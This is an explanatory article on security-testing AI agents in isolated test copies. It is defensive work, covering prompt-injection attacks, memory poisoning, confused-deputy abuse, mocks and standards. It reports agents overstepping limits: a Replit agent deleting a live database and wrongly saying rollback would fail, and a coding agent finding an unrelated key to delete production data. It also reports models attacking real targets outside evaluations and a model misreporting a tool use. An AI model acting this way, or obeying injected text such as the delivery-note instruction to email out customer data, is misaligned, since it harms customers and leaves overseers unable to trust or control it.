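# Security reviews of AI agents in non-production environments: isolation, access controls and written approval

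## What a security review of an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools over many steps. Language models are the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A security review is an organised attempt to find out how someone could attack or misuse an agent. Reviewers inspect the agent's design and settings and stage attacks to see which ones work. A successful attack on an agent in live use can move real money or expose real records, so organisations usually run these tests on a separate copy, after someone with the authority to approve them has done so in writing.

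### The parts of an agent

An online retailer might use an agent for customer service. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, confirms that the parcel shipped last week, refunds the price and emails a confirmation. No programmer wrote out this sequence of steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input.

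The model is only one part of this system. The retailer rents it from a developer, and on its own it only turns text into more text. A program called the harness gives the model its instructions, which the retailer writes in plain English: be polite, refund only late or damaged goods, and pass any refund above $200 to an employee. The agent also has tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something outside itself. This agent's tools look up orders, issue refunds and send email from the retailer's address. When the model produces a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text.

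The agent also has a memory, where it stores notes, such as a customer's preference for refunds over replacements, for use in later conversations. It holds credentials, the digital keys that identify it to the order database, the payment service and the mail server. It is connected to a second agent, which handles billing and acts on requests from the first. The credentials matter most to a reviewer because they set the outer limit of what the agent can do. If the payment key accepts refunds of any size, the $200 limit exists only in the agent's instructions and holds only as long as the model follows them.

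### What reviewers look for

The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), published by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, is a manual for this work. Red teaming means playing the attacker to find weaknesses. Huang (2025), the guide's lead author, and several dozen contributors sort the threats to agents into twelve categories and give test steps for each. They wrote mainly for agent developers and experienced penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. They also warn that some of the methods are emerging practice and not yet established standards. The guide does not cover ranking the risks or repairing the faults.

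The category "goal and instruction manipulation" includes prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, in which an outsider places text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the text to the agent, from indirect injection, in which the agent encounters the text in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. At the retailer, an attacker could place a cheap order and write in the delivery notes that any assistant reading them must email ten other customers' details to an outside address. When the agent later looks up that order, the model receives the note in the same stream of text as the retailer's instructions, and nothing in the stream reliably separates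 commands from data.

Models differ in how well they resist prompt injection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round, so it helps testers to start with attacks that have already beaten a strong model. Reviewers also do well to assume that some injection will get through, and to spend much of their time on what it could do next.

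For that second question, the Frontier Model Forum cites a rule of thumb that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The danger to private data rises sharply when one agent can read private data, takes in content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. The customer-service agent meets all three conditions because it reads order records, receives messages from strangers and sends email. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack in the delivery notes. The retailer might let the email tool write only to the address on the order under discussion, but the agent could then no longer forward a complaint to the courier.

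Excess permissions belong to the guide's first category, "authorization and control hijacking". Testers give the agent a task that needs temporary extra rights, try to use those rights for something unrelated, and then audit the agent's permissions to confirm that it no longer has them. They also look for a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with few rights manipulates into using its own greater ones. For example, a customer who has no access to the payment system might persuade an agent that does to use it for them.

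*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, describes a hypothetical attack on a customer-support agent. A company adds another supplier's scheduling component to the agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent still relies on stored permission decisions, so the attacker can call account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves into the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. No single fault is dramatic, and a review that left out either the supplier's component or the neighbouring agents would probably have missed how the faults connect.

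Tool misuse means using a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose, such as when an agent refunds goods that arrived in perfect condition. The guide has no separate category for it and spreads the relevant tests across several others. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists it separately. This list comes from OWASP, a software-security organisation whose AI Exchange project co-produced the guide. It links several of its entries to real incidents, including tool misuse to a case involving Amazon's assistant Q and memory poisoning to an attack on Google's Gemini. The two lists overlap heavily, and a reviewer could work from either. The Top 10, which is the later list, gives more prominence to polished explanations that mislead a human into approving something harmful.

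Huang has testers check for leaked data by opening several sessions with the agent, entering sensitive information in one and trying to retrieve it from another. For the retailer, a tester would pose as two customers and, as the second, ask the agent where the first one lives. To test for corrupted memory, the tester plants a false note, such as one saying that a customer has standing approval for refunds without inspection. The tester then closes the conversation and makes an ordinary request in a later one to see whether the note still affects what the agent does. The Frontier Model Forum considers such faults hard to detect because an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source has disappeared.

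Several of the remaining categories cover what happens after something goes wrong. Testers check whether an alert reaches a human when the agent crosses a threshold, how far a compromise of one agent spreads to others (the "blast radius"), and whether an investigator can reconstruct who did what from the logs. Other categories cover false statements that the model generates and then acts on, poisoned reference material, forged messages between agents, attempts to exhaust computing resources, tampered software components, and agents that control machinery or other critical systems. The last category hardly applies to a shop that sells kettles, so sensible reviewers would leave it out and record the omission.

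### How this differs from testing a chatbot

A tester who attacks a chatbot can check its answers for insults, leaked secrets or instructions for making a weapon, but an agent's answers are poor evidence of what it did. A customer-service agent can write a courteous refusal after it has already called the refund tool, or announce a refund that never took place, so the tester has to look at the payment records and the outgoing mail. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* likewise notes that, for attacks that trigger actions, checking downstream, where the effect would appear, usually works better than scanning the model's output.

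OWASP AI Exchange divides a penetration test of an agent into tests of the model's reasoning, tool execution, the underlying infrastructure and communication between agents. This lets a tester check access controls without involving the model. For an agent with a $200 refund limit, the tester uses the agent's credentials to send a $5,000 refund request directly to the system that controls access to payments. If the system accepts the request, the limit existed only in the agent's instructions, and a successful prompt injection can remove it. If the system refuses, the limit holds however badly the model behaves. This test is also more reliable than trying to persuade the agent to issue the refund, because access controls follow fixed rules, while a model may respond differently to the same words.

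Because of that variability, OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report the rate at which an attack succeeds, since a single pass or fail is weak evidence. Suppose an injection works in 2 of every 100 attempts. A single trial will most likely miss the weakness, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. Long conversations also need their own tests, because an agent that refuses a request in the first message may grant it after ten messages of gradual reframing.

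### Production, test instances and two kinds of sandbox

Production is the live system that serves real users and holds real data. A test instance is a separate copy of a system that an organisation keeps for testing. Platforms sell such copies under several names, including "staging", "sub-production" and "sandbox". The name "sandbox" causes confusion because security engineers use it to mean an isolated computing environment that limits what code or an agent can reach. The Frontier Model Forum clearly means isolation when it recommends sandboxing the environment in which an agent runs. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to use "sandbox environments" before production deployment could refer to either.

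A platform's test instance may not be isolated from live systems. If a retailer copies its agent into a test instance and the copy keeps a working payment key, the copy can send real refunds. An agent in an isolated environment can't send refunds, but it may also have no order records to look up, so the test would show little about how the live agent would behave. It is clearer to reserve "sandbox" for the isolated environment and call the platform's copy a "test instance", even if the platform's menus use a different name.

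### Three activities that share a vocabulary

The attacks discussed so far target an agent to test its defences. People also use the terms "AI", "red team" and "penetration test" when describing two other kinds of work, which carry different risks.

An AI agent can be either the attacker or the target in a security test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents as attackers, setting several of them and ten human professionals to find weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional, but the agents raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces. Such a test finds faults in the network but doesn't show whether an outsider could hijack the agents.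 The Frontier Model Forum also treats the security of agents as a separate subject from criminals' use of agents in attacks. One exercise can combine both kinds of test, since a tester may well use an attacking agent to probe the one under review.

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can carry out attacks, usually on a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's hardest range yet. The range has no deliberately planted way in, and its security controls are stronger than those of The Last Ones, an earlier range that simulated a small, weakly defended company network. Both OpenAI models in the title broke through in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

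A model that scores well on a range may still be easy to hijack, and CAISI found no consistent link between a model's general capability and its resistance to hijacking. The two kinds of test also call for different precautions. When testing the retailer's agent, the main worry is that an attack succeeds and the agent does damage with its own tools. In a cyber evaluation, the worry is that a model skilled at attacking systems, running with its safeguards off, finds a way out of the range.

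### Whose permission and safety are at stake

The retailer owns the agent and can agree to attacks on it, but much of what the agent interacts with belongs to others. The agent may run on a platform, such as Salesforce or ServiceNow, that also serves other customers. The model provider receives every test prompt, and a test attack can look the same to the provider as a real one. The tester, whether an employee or a hired firm, does things that would count as intrusion without permission, so they need written terms, called rules of engagement, that specify what the test may touch.

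The agent may also affect outsiders who have not agreed to anything, including the customers in the order database, the payment company and anyone the email tool can reach. Cyber evaluations can affect even more outsiders. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to recent incidents in which AI systems, prompted only to complete an evaluation, attacked real targets outside its bounds. In some cases they attacked through the software supply chain, the shared components on which many organisations' programs depend.

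## Why test attacks are kept away from live agents

When testers attack an ordinary website, they can usually decide how much damage a successful attack will do. For example, when AWS Security Agent, an automated penetration tester sold by Amazon Web Services, finds a way to inject commands into a database, it reads the database's version number, which proves the fault without deleting anything. Testers who attack an AI agent have less control, because they write only the text, and the model chooses which tools to call and what values to give them. An injection written to obtain one small refund may produce a large refund, several refunds or none.

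AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* argues for testing agents outside production. It is an entry in AWS's Agentic AI Lens, a collection of design advice for agent builders, and it starts from the premise that an agent under test "is an agent executing exploit attempts". AWS has a commercial interest, since the entry recommends Security Agent and AWS's own services for storing passwords and logs. The entry rates the risk of ignoring its advice as medium and cites no incidents or figures. Still, anyone who knows how an agent works can check the reasoning, and the retailer's customer-service agent illustrates each part of it.

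### How a test attack does damage

The most obvious harm comes from the agent actually calling the tool. Suppose a tester tries the delivery-note attack in the live shop, and the agent emails ten customers' names and addresses to an outside email account. Nothing marks the message as a test, so the mail server delivers it, and nobody can call it back. Careful testers would use an account of their own, which keeps the details from strangers, but the retailer has still sent personal data somewhere its customers never expected it to go.

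Text from a test can also stay in the agent's memory and affect later users. Suppose a tester plants a note on a live agent saying that refunds need no inspection. If the agent keeps separate notes for each customer, the note affects only the tester's account. If it keeps general notes on how to handle refunds, the next customer who reports a broken kettle may get a refund without an inspection, weeks after the test ended. AWS lists this as an "anti-pattern", a common practice to avoid. Deleting the planted note may not be enough, because the agent may have summarised it in other notes or passed it to the billing agent in different words. Restoring the whole memory from an earlier copy removes the false notes, but also everything the agent has learned from real customers since.

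Testing a live agent can also leave customers' personal data in the test records. Testers keep prompts, replies and tool calls as evidence. To show that a live agent reveals one customer's address to another, a tester has to retrieve a real address, which then appears in the transcript, the logs and perhaps a screenshot in the final report. Developers, managers and outside auditors may read that report. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that penetration tests may expose legally protected information to the testers. It suggests using contracts or the rules of engagement to specify how testers must protect that information.

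Credentials can leak in the same way. If testers use a shared key, or one that never expires, a copy may remain in a log or findings report, where any reader could use it. AWS therefore recommends separate credentials for testing and new ones after each round.

An agent's action may also set off others. When the retailer's agent issues a refund, the payment company moves money, the accounts change, and the warehouse may book a courier to collect the kettle. If a tester cancels the refund an hour later, any courier already booked is still booked. Few people in a company know all of these connections, and the testers, who may come from outside, probably know fewer. AWS gives this as a reason to keep even its own product away from live systems. The product uses mild attacks and limits its traffic, but AWS warns that it could still interact with a customer's business logic in unintended or unpredictable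 ways.

Finally, the company's security staff may mistake the test for an attack. AWS says testing in production can trigger security alerts and incident response, as well as alter data and slow the service. If the retailer's security staff see the agent emailing customer records to an unknown address, they ought to revoke its keys and shut it down, and real customers then lose the service. Warning the staff beforehand avoids the false alarm, but they may then dismiss a real attack that arrives during the test.

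These harms are harder to control when the attacker is also an AI agent. Customers of Security Agent cannot review its plan in advance, because it makes the plan as it explores. They can watch the logs and stop a run that is going wrong, but most runs last up to 16 hours and few people will watch for that long. AWS advises customers to use the product only before production. This advice is unlikely to be a sales pitch, because it makes the product slightly less convenient to buy, though it may also protect AWS from complaints. The product also has a narrower purpose than the Lens entry might suggest. Its published risk types are all web-application faults and do not include prompt injection, so a company would need other tools to test for that.

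### What repeated runs do to the odds

Testers repeat each attack to measure its success rate, and on a live system each repetition could do harm. For example, if the retailer's testers run 200 attacks 5 times each, and 4 per cent of the 1,000 runs obtain a $50 refund, the agent pays 40 refunds totalling $2,000. It may also send 40 real confirmation emails.

A retailer can afford to lose $2,000, and can get the money back if the refunds go to the testers' own cards, but nobody can be sure that each loss will stay at $50. If the agent's $200 refund limit exists only in its instructions, a single run could obtain $5,000, more than twice the total from 40 refunds of $50. The 960 runs that obtain no refund may also have effects, such as a planted note or a pointless request for an employee's approval.

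The chance that a test does at least some harm follows from the same calculation as an attacker's odds over many attempts. Let *q* be the chance that a single run causes a harmful action. The run is then harmless with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent runs are all harmless with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 1 per cent and the testers make 300 runs, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. For that chance to be 5 per cent over the same 300 runs, *q* would have to be about 1 in 5,800. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *q* is no higher than that, the team would need about 17,500 runs without a harmful action, and they would have to do those runs on a copy anyway.

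The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that *q* is the same for each. In real tests, five repetitions of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 1 attack in 100 always works and the others never do. The 300 runs are then only 60 separate chances, and the probability of any harm falls to 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 per cent. The average number of harmful actions is still 3, but they come five at a time. Memory can raise the risk instead, because a note planted in one run may make later runs more dangerous. The 95 per cent is therefore a rough guide, but even in the extreme case the retailer has nearly an even chance of harming someone.

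### Two accidents with production data

Two well-documented accidents give an idea of how large the harm can be. Both happened in ordinary use, with no attacker and no security test, so they can't be used to estimate how often tests go wrong.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit, a service on which people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), during a declared freeze on changes the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". Replit then introduced automatic separation between development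 and production databases, a precaution that a security tester would also want.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, described the accident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. When some credentials did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the database's attached backups.

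The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the missing data, apparently in full.

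Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the accident, that narrower keys existed, but conceded that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that the agent found a key with access to far more than its task required. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, but that key connected it to production. A security test in staging would have put the live database at risk in the same way. The next section covers how to build a copy without such connections.

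### Read-only agents and reversible actions

Both companies recovered their data, and the case against live testing is weaker when people can undo what an agent does. The Stack pointed out that, before the accident, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that returned an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. At Railway, customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Abdelwahab reports that the company has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. With that delay, a test attack that deleted a volume would be a nuisance if someone noticed within two days.

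On a live system, however, a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint. If the retailer rolls back its order database to undo a morning's testing, it also loses the orders that real customers placed that morning. A rollback also can't undo effects outside the database, such as an email that has already been sent. Railway recovered the PocketOS data too late to help the people waiting for their cars on Saturday.

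The argument is weaker still for an agent that can only read. Suppose the retailer had a second agent that answers questions about kettles from the published manuals, with no memory and no access to customer records. A successful attack might make it give the tester a foolish answer, use some computing time and perhaps raise an alert. Building a faithful copy could easily cost more than the harm it would prevent, so testing the live agent is reasonable.

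Testers should check that an agent described as read-only actually is. An agent that reads customer records can still put real addresses into the test logs. One that stores notes for later conversations is writing data, even if its owners consider memory internal. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing in the retailer's systems, but an attacker may be able to make the agent request a web address containing a customer's details, which sends them to whoever runs that website. The customer-service agent described earlier fails all of these checks, and it can also spend money.

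### What the standards require

Companies separated test systems from live ones long before AI agents existed, and the main security standards already include this practice. The three standards below were not written for agents, and they bind different organisations.

NIST's catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies. Their contractors and cloud providers take on its rules through contracts and an approval scheme called FedRAMP, and it is voluntary for other companies. NIST asks organisations to analyse changes "in a separate test environment" before making them in the operational one. The separation can be physical or logical, but it must prevent activity in the test environment from affecting live operations and keep live information from accidentally entering the test environment. PocketOS's staging environment would have failed the requirement to protect live operations.

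This rule, CM-4(1), does not apply to every federal system. Agencies start from one of three baselines, sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An online copy of the catalogue, myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, places the rule in the high-impact baseline. Cloudaware's *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments (H)* also lists it among the FedRAMP requirements for high-impact cloud services. The latest release of the catalogue, 5.2.0, focuses on software updates and patches, and NIST (2025) left the baselines unchanged.

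In a further rule, SA-3(2), NIST wants organisations to approve, document and control the use of live data in test environments, and to protect those environments as strongly as the data requires. It recommends dummy data to reduce the risk. *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, the copy of the rule on myctrl.tools, has no baseline label, which suggests that agencies adopt the rule only when they decide they need it.

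ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is an international standard for managing information security. Control 8.31 calls for organisations to separate and secure their development, test and production environments, and control 8.33 covers how they select, protect and manage test information. Control 8.34 requires the tester and the appropriate managers to plan and agree on audits and similar tests of operational systems. The standard is voluntary, but a contract can make it binding, and many companies seek certification because their customers demand it. A certified company may leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

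The retailer takes card payments, so it also has to follow PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. Card companies and banks impose it by contract on businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Version 4.0.1 requires these businesses to separate pre-production environments from production and to enforce the separation with access controls, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3*, a page on an unofficial reference site. A written policy alone would therefore not satisfy the standard. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* adds that staff roles must also be separated between the two environments, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live.

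PCI DSS is stricter than NIST about test data. According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5*, businesses may not use live card numbers in pre-production unless they treat that environment as part of their protected card systems and apply all of the standard's relevant rules to it. For most companies, made-up numbers will be much cheaper. Businesses must also remove test data and test accounts before a system goes into production, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.6*. For an agent, that would sensibly include any notes testers have planted in its memory.

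None of these rules forbids a penetration test of a live system. NIST's rule on separate environments applies to checking changes before release. A new model or rewritten instructions would probably count as a change, but an annual test of an unchanged agent would not. On penetration testing itself, NIST says only that it may take place mainly in a laboratory. ISO assumes in control 8.34 that some tests will involve operational systems, and some laws require live tests. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains PCI DSS, does not let an assessor complete an assessment from a pre-production environment alone, because some checks, such as whether the audit logs capture the necessary information, are impossible until the real system is running.

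## Building a test copy that behaves like the live agent

Testing a separate copy protects the live system, but the results may not hold for the live agent. AWS asks for a test environment similar enough to production to produce valid findings, but isolated enough that no attack can reach real resources. These requirements conflict because every real connection the builders replace makes the copy safer but a little less like the original, so they have to decide which differences matter.

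Even when a developer tests its own model, the test copy can behave differently from the live one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecast the misbehaviour of GPT-5.4 by having it answer real conversations, with identifying details removed, in a test environment. In one type of misbehaviour, the model used a web-browsing tool as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the live rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test and live environments. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

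### What to copy

The copy needs the same model version and settings as the live agent, because resistance to injection can change between versions. It also needs the same harness, the retailer's instructions word for word, and the same tool names and descriptions, which affect which tools the model calls.

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) measured how much this surrounding text matters in *ClawsBench*. They built mocks of Slack and four Google services, including Gmail. A mock answers the agent as the real tool would, but without the real effect. Six models attempted 44 office tasks, 24 of which gave them a chance to do harm, such as sharing confidential files. Without guides to the tools and a page of working rules, the models completed at most 8 per cent of the ordinary tasks and acted harmfully in at most 4 per cent of the safety runs. With both, they completed 39 to 63 per cent, and harmful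 actions rose to between 7 and 23 per cent. A copy without the live agent's instructions would have looked safe only because the agent could barely use its tools. Results also varied with the harness. Given the same guides and rules, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted harmfully in 23 per cent of safety runs in one harness and 33 per cent in another.

A test copy should let the agent act through tools, because an agent that can only describe what it would do may behave differently. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared two models with and without tools in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, using the same prompts and rules. Both models obeyed every rule when they could only write text, but broke the rules in up to 85 per cent of cases when they had tools to carry out transactions. Two models in one artificial setting can't establish a general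 rate, but the gap is large enough to justify testing with tools.

The test copy's permissions should also match those in production. If the live payment system refuses refunds above $200, the test version must refuse them too. Developers often give a test system broad permissions to save time, and testers then report faults that production does not have. Testers also miss real faults when the permissions are too narrow.

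The builders also have to copy the data flows, which are the routes by which text enters and leaves the model. At the retailer, these include customers' messages, order records, requests to the billing agent and the queue where employees approve large refunds. If the test version of the order look-up leaves out the delivery notes, nobody can test the attack hidden in them.

### What to keep separate

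AWS recommends separate agent instances with their own memory stores, permission boundaries and tool endpoints (the addresses where tools receive requests). Under its guidance, the team builds this environment, puts the test credentials in a secure store, lists the endpoints, tools and data stores the test may touch, and enforces those limits with network and permission rules. The team then confirms that the logs work and checks them after each assessment for unintended interactions.

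Starting the test copy with an empty memory would keep it separate from the live agent's memory, but it would be unrealistic because the live agent has months of notes. Copying those notes would bring customers' details into the test environment. The retailer could instead invent notes of the same kinds and save a snapshot of the whole environment. Li and colleagues restore their mock services from a snapshot so each run starts from the same state. In a security test, this also keeps a planted note from carrying over into the next run.

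When several agents work together, AWS advises testing the links between them before the full chain. The retailer's testers could first send the billing agent a forged request for a $5,000 refund that appears to come from the customer-service agent. If the billing agent pays, the testers have found a fault in how it checks requests. If they started with a customer's message and ran the whole chain instead, the same refund could result from a fault in either agent or in the link between them, and they would have to work out which.

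The full chain still needs its own test. In *ClawsBench*, the rate of harmful actions was about 10 percentage points higher on tasks that spanned several services than on single-service tasks, although Li and colleagues caution that the multi-service tasks may simply have been more complex.

### Mocks with fixed answers

The tools that act on the outside world are the hardest part to copy. The retailer has roughly four ways to supply a refund tool, and it can combine them.

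The simplest stand-in for the payment system is a mock that answers every request with "refund issued" and records the order number and amount. It shows whether an injection can make the agent request a $5,000 refund. Because the reply is always the same, any difference between runs comes from the agent or the attack. The mock can't show whether the real payment system would have refused the request, or what the agent would have done next. *Gecko* (2026), a paper on simulated tools, describes hand-written mocks as precise in the cases they were written to handle but hard to extend to others.

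A fixed answer also causes problems when a task takes several steps. After a simulated refund, the order look-up still shows the order as unrefunded, so the agent may issue a second refund. A better mock keeps its own records. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating agent safety tests, the simulated tools update a temporary record of the scenario and answer from it. They contact no real services and need no real credentials.

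Programmers who write a mock from the documentation alone will probably get much of it wrong. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, an office platform, and compared them with 50 recorded calls to the real service. Tools written from the documentation gave the right outcome 58 per cent of the time. They rejected 13 of the 25 calls that had succeeded and accepted 8 of the 25 that had failed. When the model also had recordings of real calls, including deliberately faulty ones, the figure rose to 94 per cent. A mock refund tool with similar errors might refuse a legitimate partial refund or pay back more than the customer spent. The second error would lead reviewers to report a security flaw that doesn't exist in production.

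Li and colleagues checked their mocks against replies recorded from real accounts, fixed 11 recurring types of bug and documented 65 peculiarities of the real services. Their mocks still don't simulate delays, request limits or simultaneous users. A refund mock with the same gaps would not reveal that two requests arriving together can refund one kettle twice.

The mocks displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled", and GPT-5.4 stopped in response in 39 runs across 21 tasks. In a different harness, the same model continued despite the warning. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of harmful actions in the study, 7 per cent, and Li and colleagues attribute part of that to these refusals. A reviewer who counted them as resistance to attack would overestimate the agent's caution in live use, because the live service would not show the warning.

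### Simulation by another model

A second language model can simulate the refund tool, which saves a great deal of programming. It receives the tool's description, the current order records and the agent's request, and writes a plausible reply. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, ToolEmu used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools and needed about 15 minutes where a real test environment took about 8 hours. Human evaluators judged 68.8 per cent of the failures it found to be real risks, so nearly a third were false alarms. Newer models produce more convincing simulations than GPT-4.

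Williams and colleagues tested a newer simulator on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' replies, and another copy of GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated run side by side and had to pick the real one. At first the simulated run passed as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

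A model simulating a tool can give a convincing reply and still get the records wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current records, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for both the reply and the changes to the records. The models were almost perfect when the call changed nothing, but when it changed something, they got the resulting records right only 10 to 23 per cent of the time. In a larger set of examples, accuracy was 53 to 81 per cent for one change, 22 to 39 per cent for two and 1 to 6 per cent for five. For calls with at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in at least half of the cases where they got the records wrong.

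A refund can change the order's status, record the amount refunded, add an entry to the accounts and book a courier. A simulator might confirm the refund but omit the accounts entry, and a tester checking the accounts would conclude that the attack had failed. Some models in the study also invented rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected a request to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the records listed it as in progress. A refund simulator that made the same mistake would block an attack that the real system allows.

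The scoring counted one wrong field as a failure, even though some fields held clock times that no model could have predicted. The true risk for a refund tool is therefore probably lower than the raw figures, but still too high for a test that depends on accurate accounts. A model is better suited to writing the courier's emails or an awkward customer's complaints, while ordinary code tracks the money.

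### A vendor's test mode

Many payment companies run a second version of their service for developers. It has its own keys and made-up card numbers, and no money moves. When the test agent requests a $5,000 refund on a $40 kettle, the payment company's software checks the request and returns its usual error. The retailer learns much more about those checks this way than from a mock written from the manual.

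Test mode covers only the vendor's part of the process. It does not book the courier or update the retailer's accounts, and it may not reproduce banks' delays and refusals. The main danger is a live key left in the settings file, since the same code often works with both live and test keys. The retailer should also check whether test mode sends receipts, since one could reach a real customer whose address is in the test data.

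Other vendors offer no such mode. Wang and colleagues set up dedicated test accounts to record how Lark and similar services respond. A test account on a live service keeps other users' private records out of the agent's reach, but messages the agent sends from it to real people are still delivered.

### The real tool with read-only rights

The fourth option is to connect the agent to the live service with a key that can read but not write. This suits the order look-up, which then returns real records with all their oddities. Refunds require writing, so every refund fails. The tester learns that the agent attempted a refund, how much it asked for and how the live service refuses. The test doesn't cover anything that would follow a successful refund, such as the confirmation email and the message to the billing agent. The refusal may also lead the agent to give up or look for another way to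 pay. The test becomes dangerous if the key allows more than its label indicates, as happened at PocketOS.

In OpenAI's experiment, the simulator used read-only access to work out what each call would probably have returned. The retailer could do the same. Its stand-in would look up what the customer paid and then record the refund in a separate database. This would produce realistic refusals and consistent records, but it would also bring real data into the test.

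For most retailers, the best setup is probably the vendor's test mode for refunds and record-keeping mocks for the warehouse, accounts and email. A mock with fixed answers is good enough for a first round, when testers only want to know which attacks make the agent request a refund.

### Test data

Invented records are the safest. Li and colleagues filled their mock services with the items each task needed and unrelated material for the agent to search through. The retailer can do the same with fictional customers, and can give each one a unique address so that testers can search the outgoing mail for leaks. But invented records tend to be too tidy, lacking the misspelt streets, notes in several languages and year-long disputes that appear in real orders and that an agent may handle badly.

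Masking replaces the names, addresses and card numbers in real records with false ones. The masked data keeps much of the untidiness of the real records, but free text is hard to mask. For example, the delivery note "leave it with Mrs Okafor at number 12" still identifies a neighbour after the software has changed the customer's name.

A full copy of production keeps all the live data, so it also keeps the privacy risk. Every customer's address is then stored in a second system, often one that more people can open, and testers will be attacking an agent that can read those addresses. If the agent reveals an address to the wrong person during a test, it has leaked a real customer's data.

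In *3 Essential Testing Steps That Can Make or Break Your AI Agents*, Salesforce recommends a full copy of a customer's system for testing performance under load, but considers a partial copy sufficient for checking an agent's logic against realistic data. The company calls both kinds of copy sandboxes, and advises customers to mask the data and add realistic records. Salesforce sells these sandboxes, and the same page suggests that a customer with one full copy may need another. A security review seldom needs a full copy of the data, because one fictional customer's address is enough to show that the agent leaks addresses.

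Williams and colleagues made less accurate forecasts when they used less representative data. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These were ordinary chats, and the loss of accuracy could be larger for agents that depend on detailed records.

### Simulated tools in the 2026 joint testing exercise

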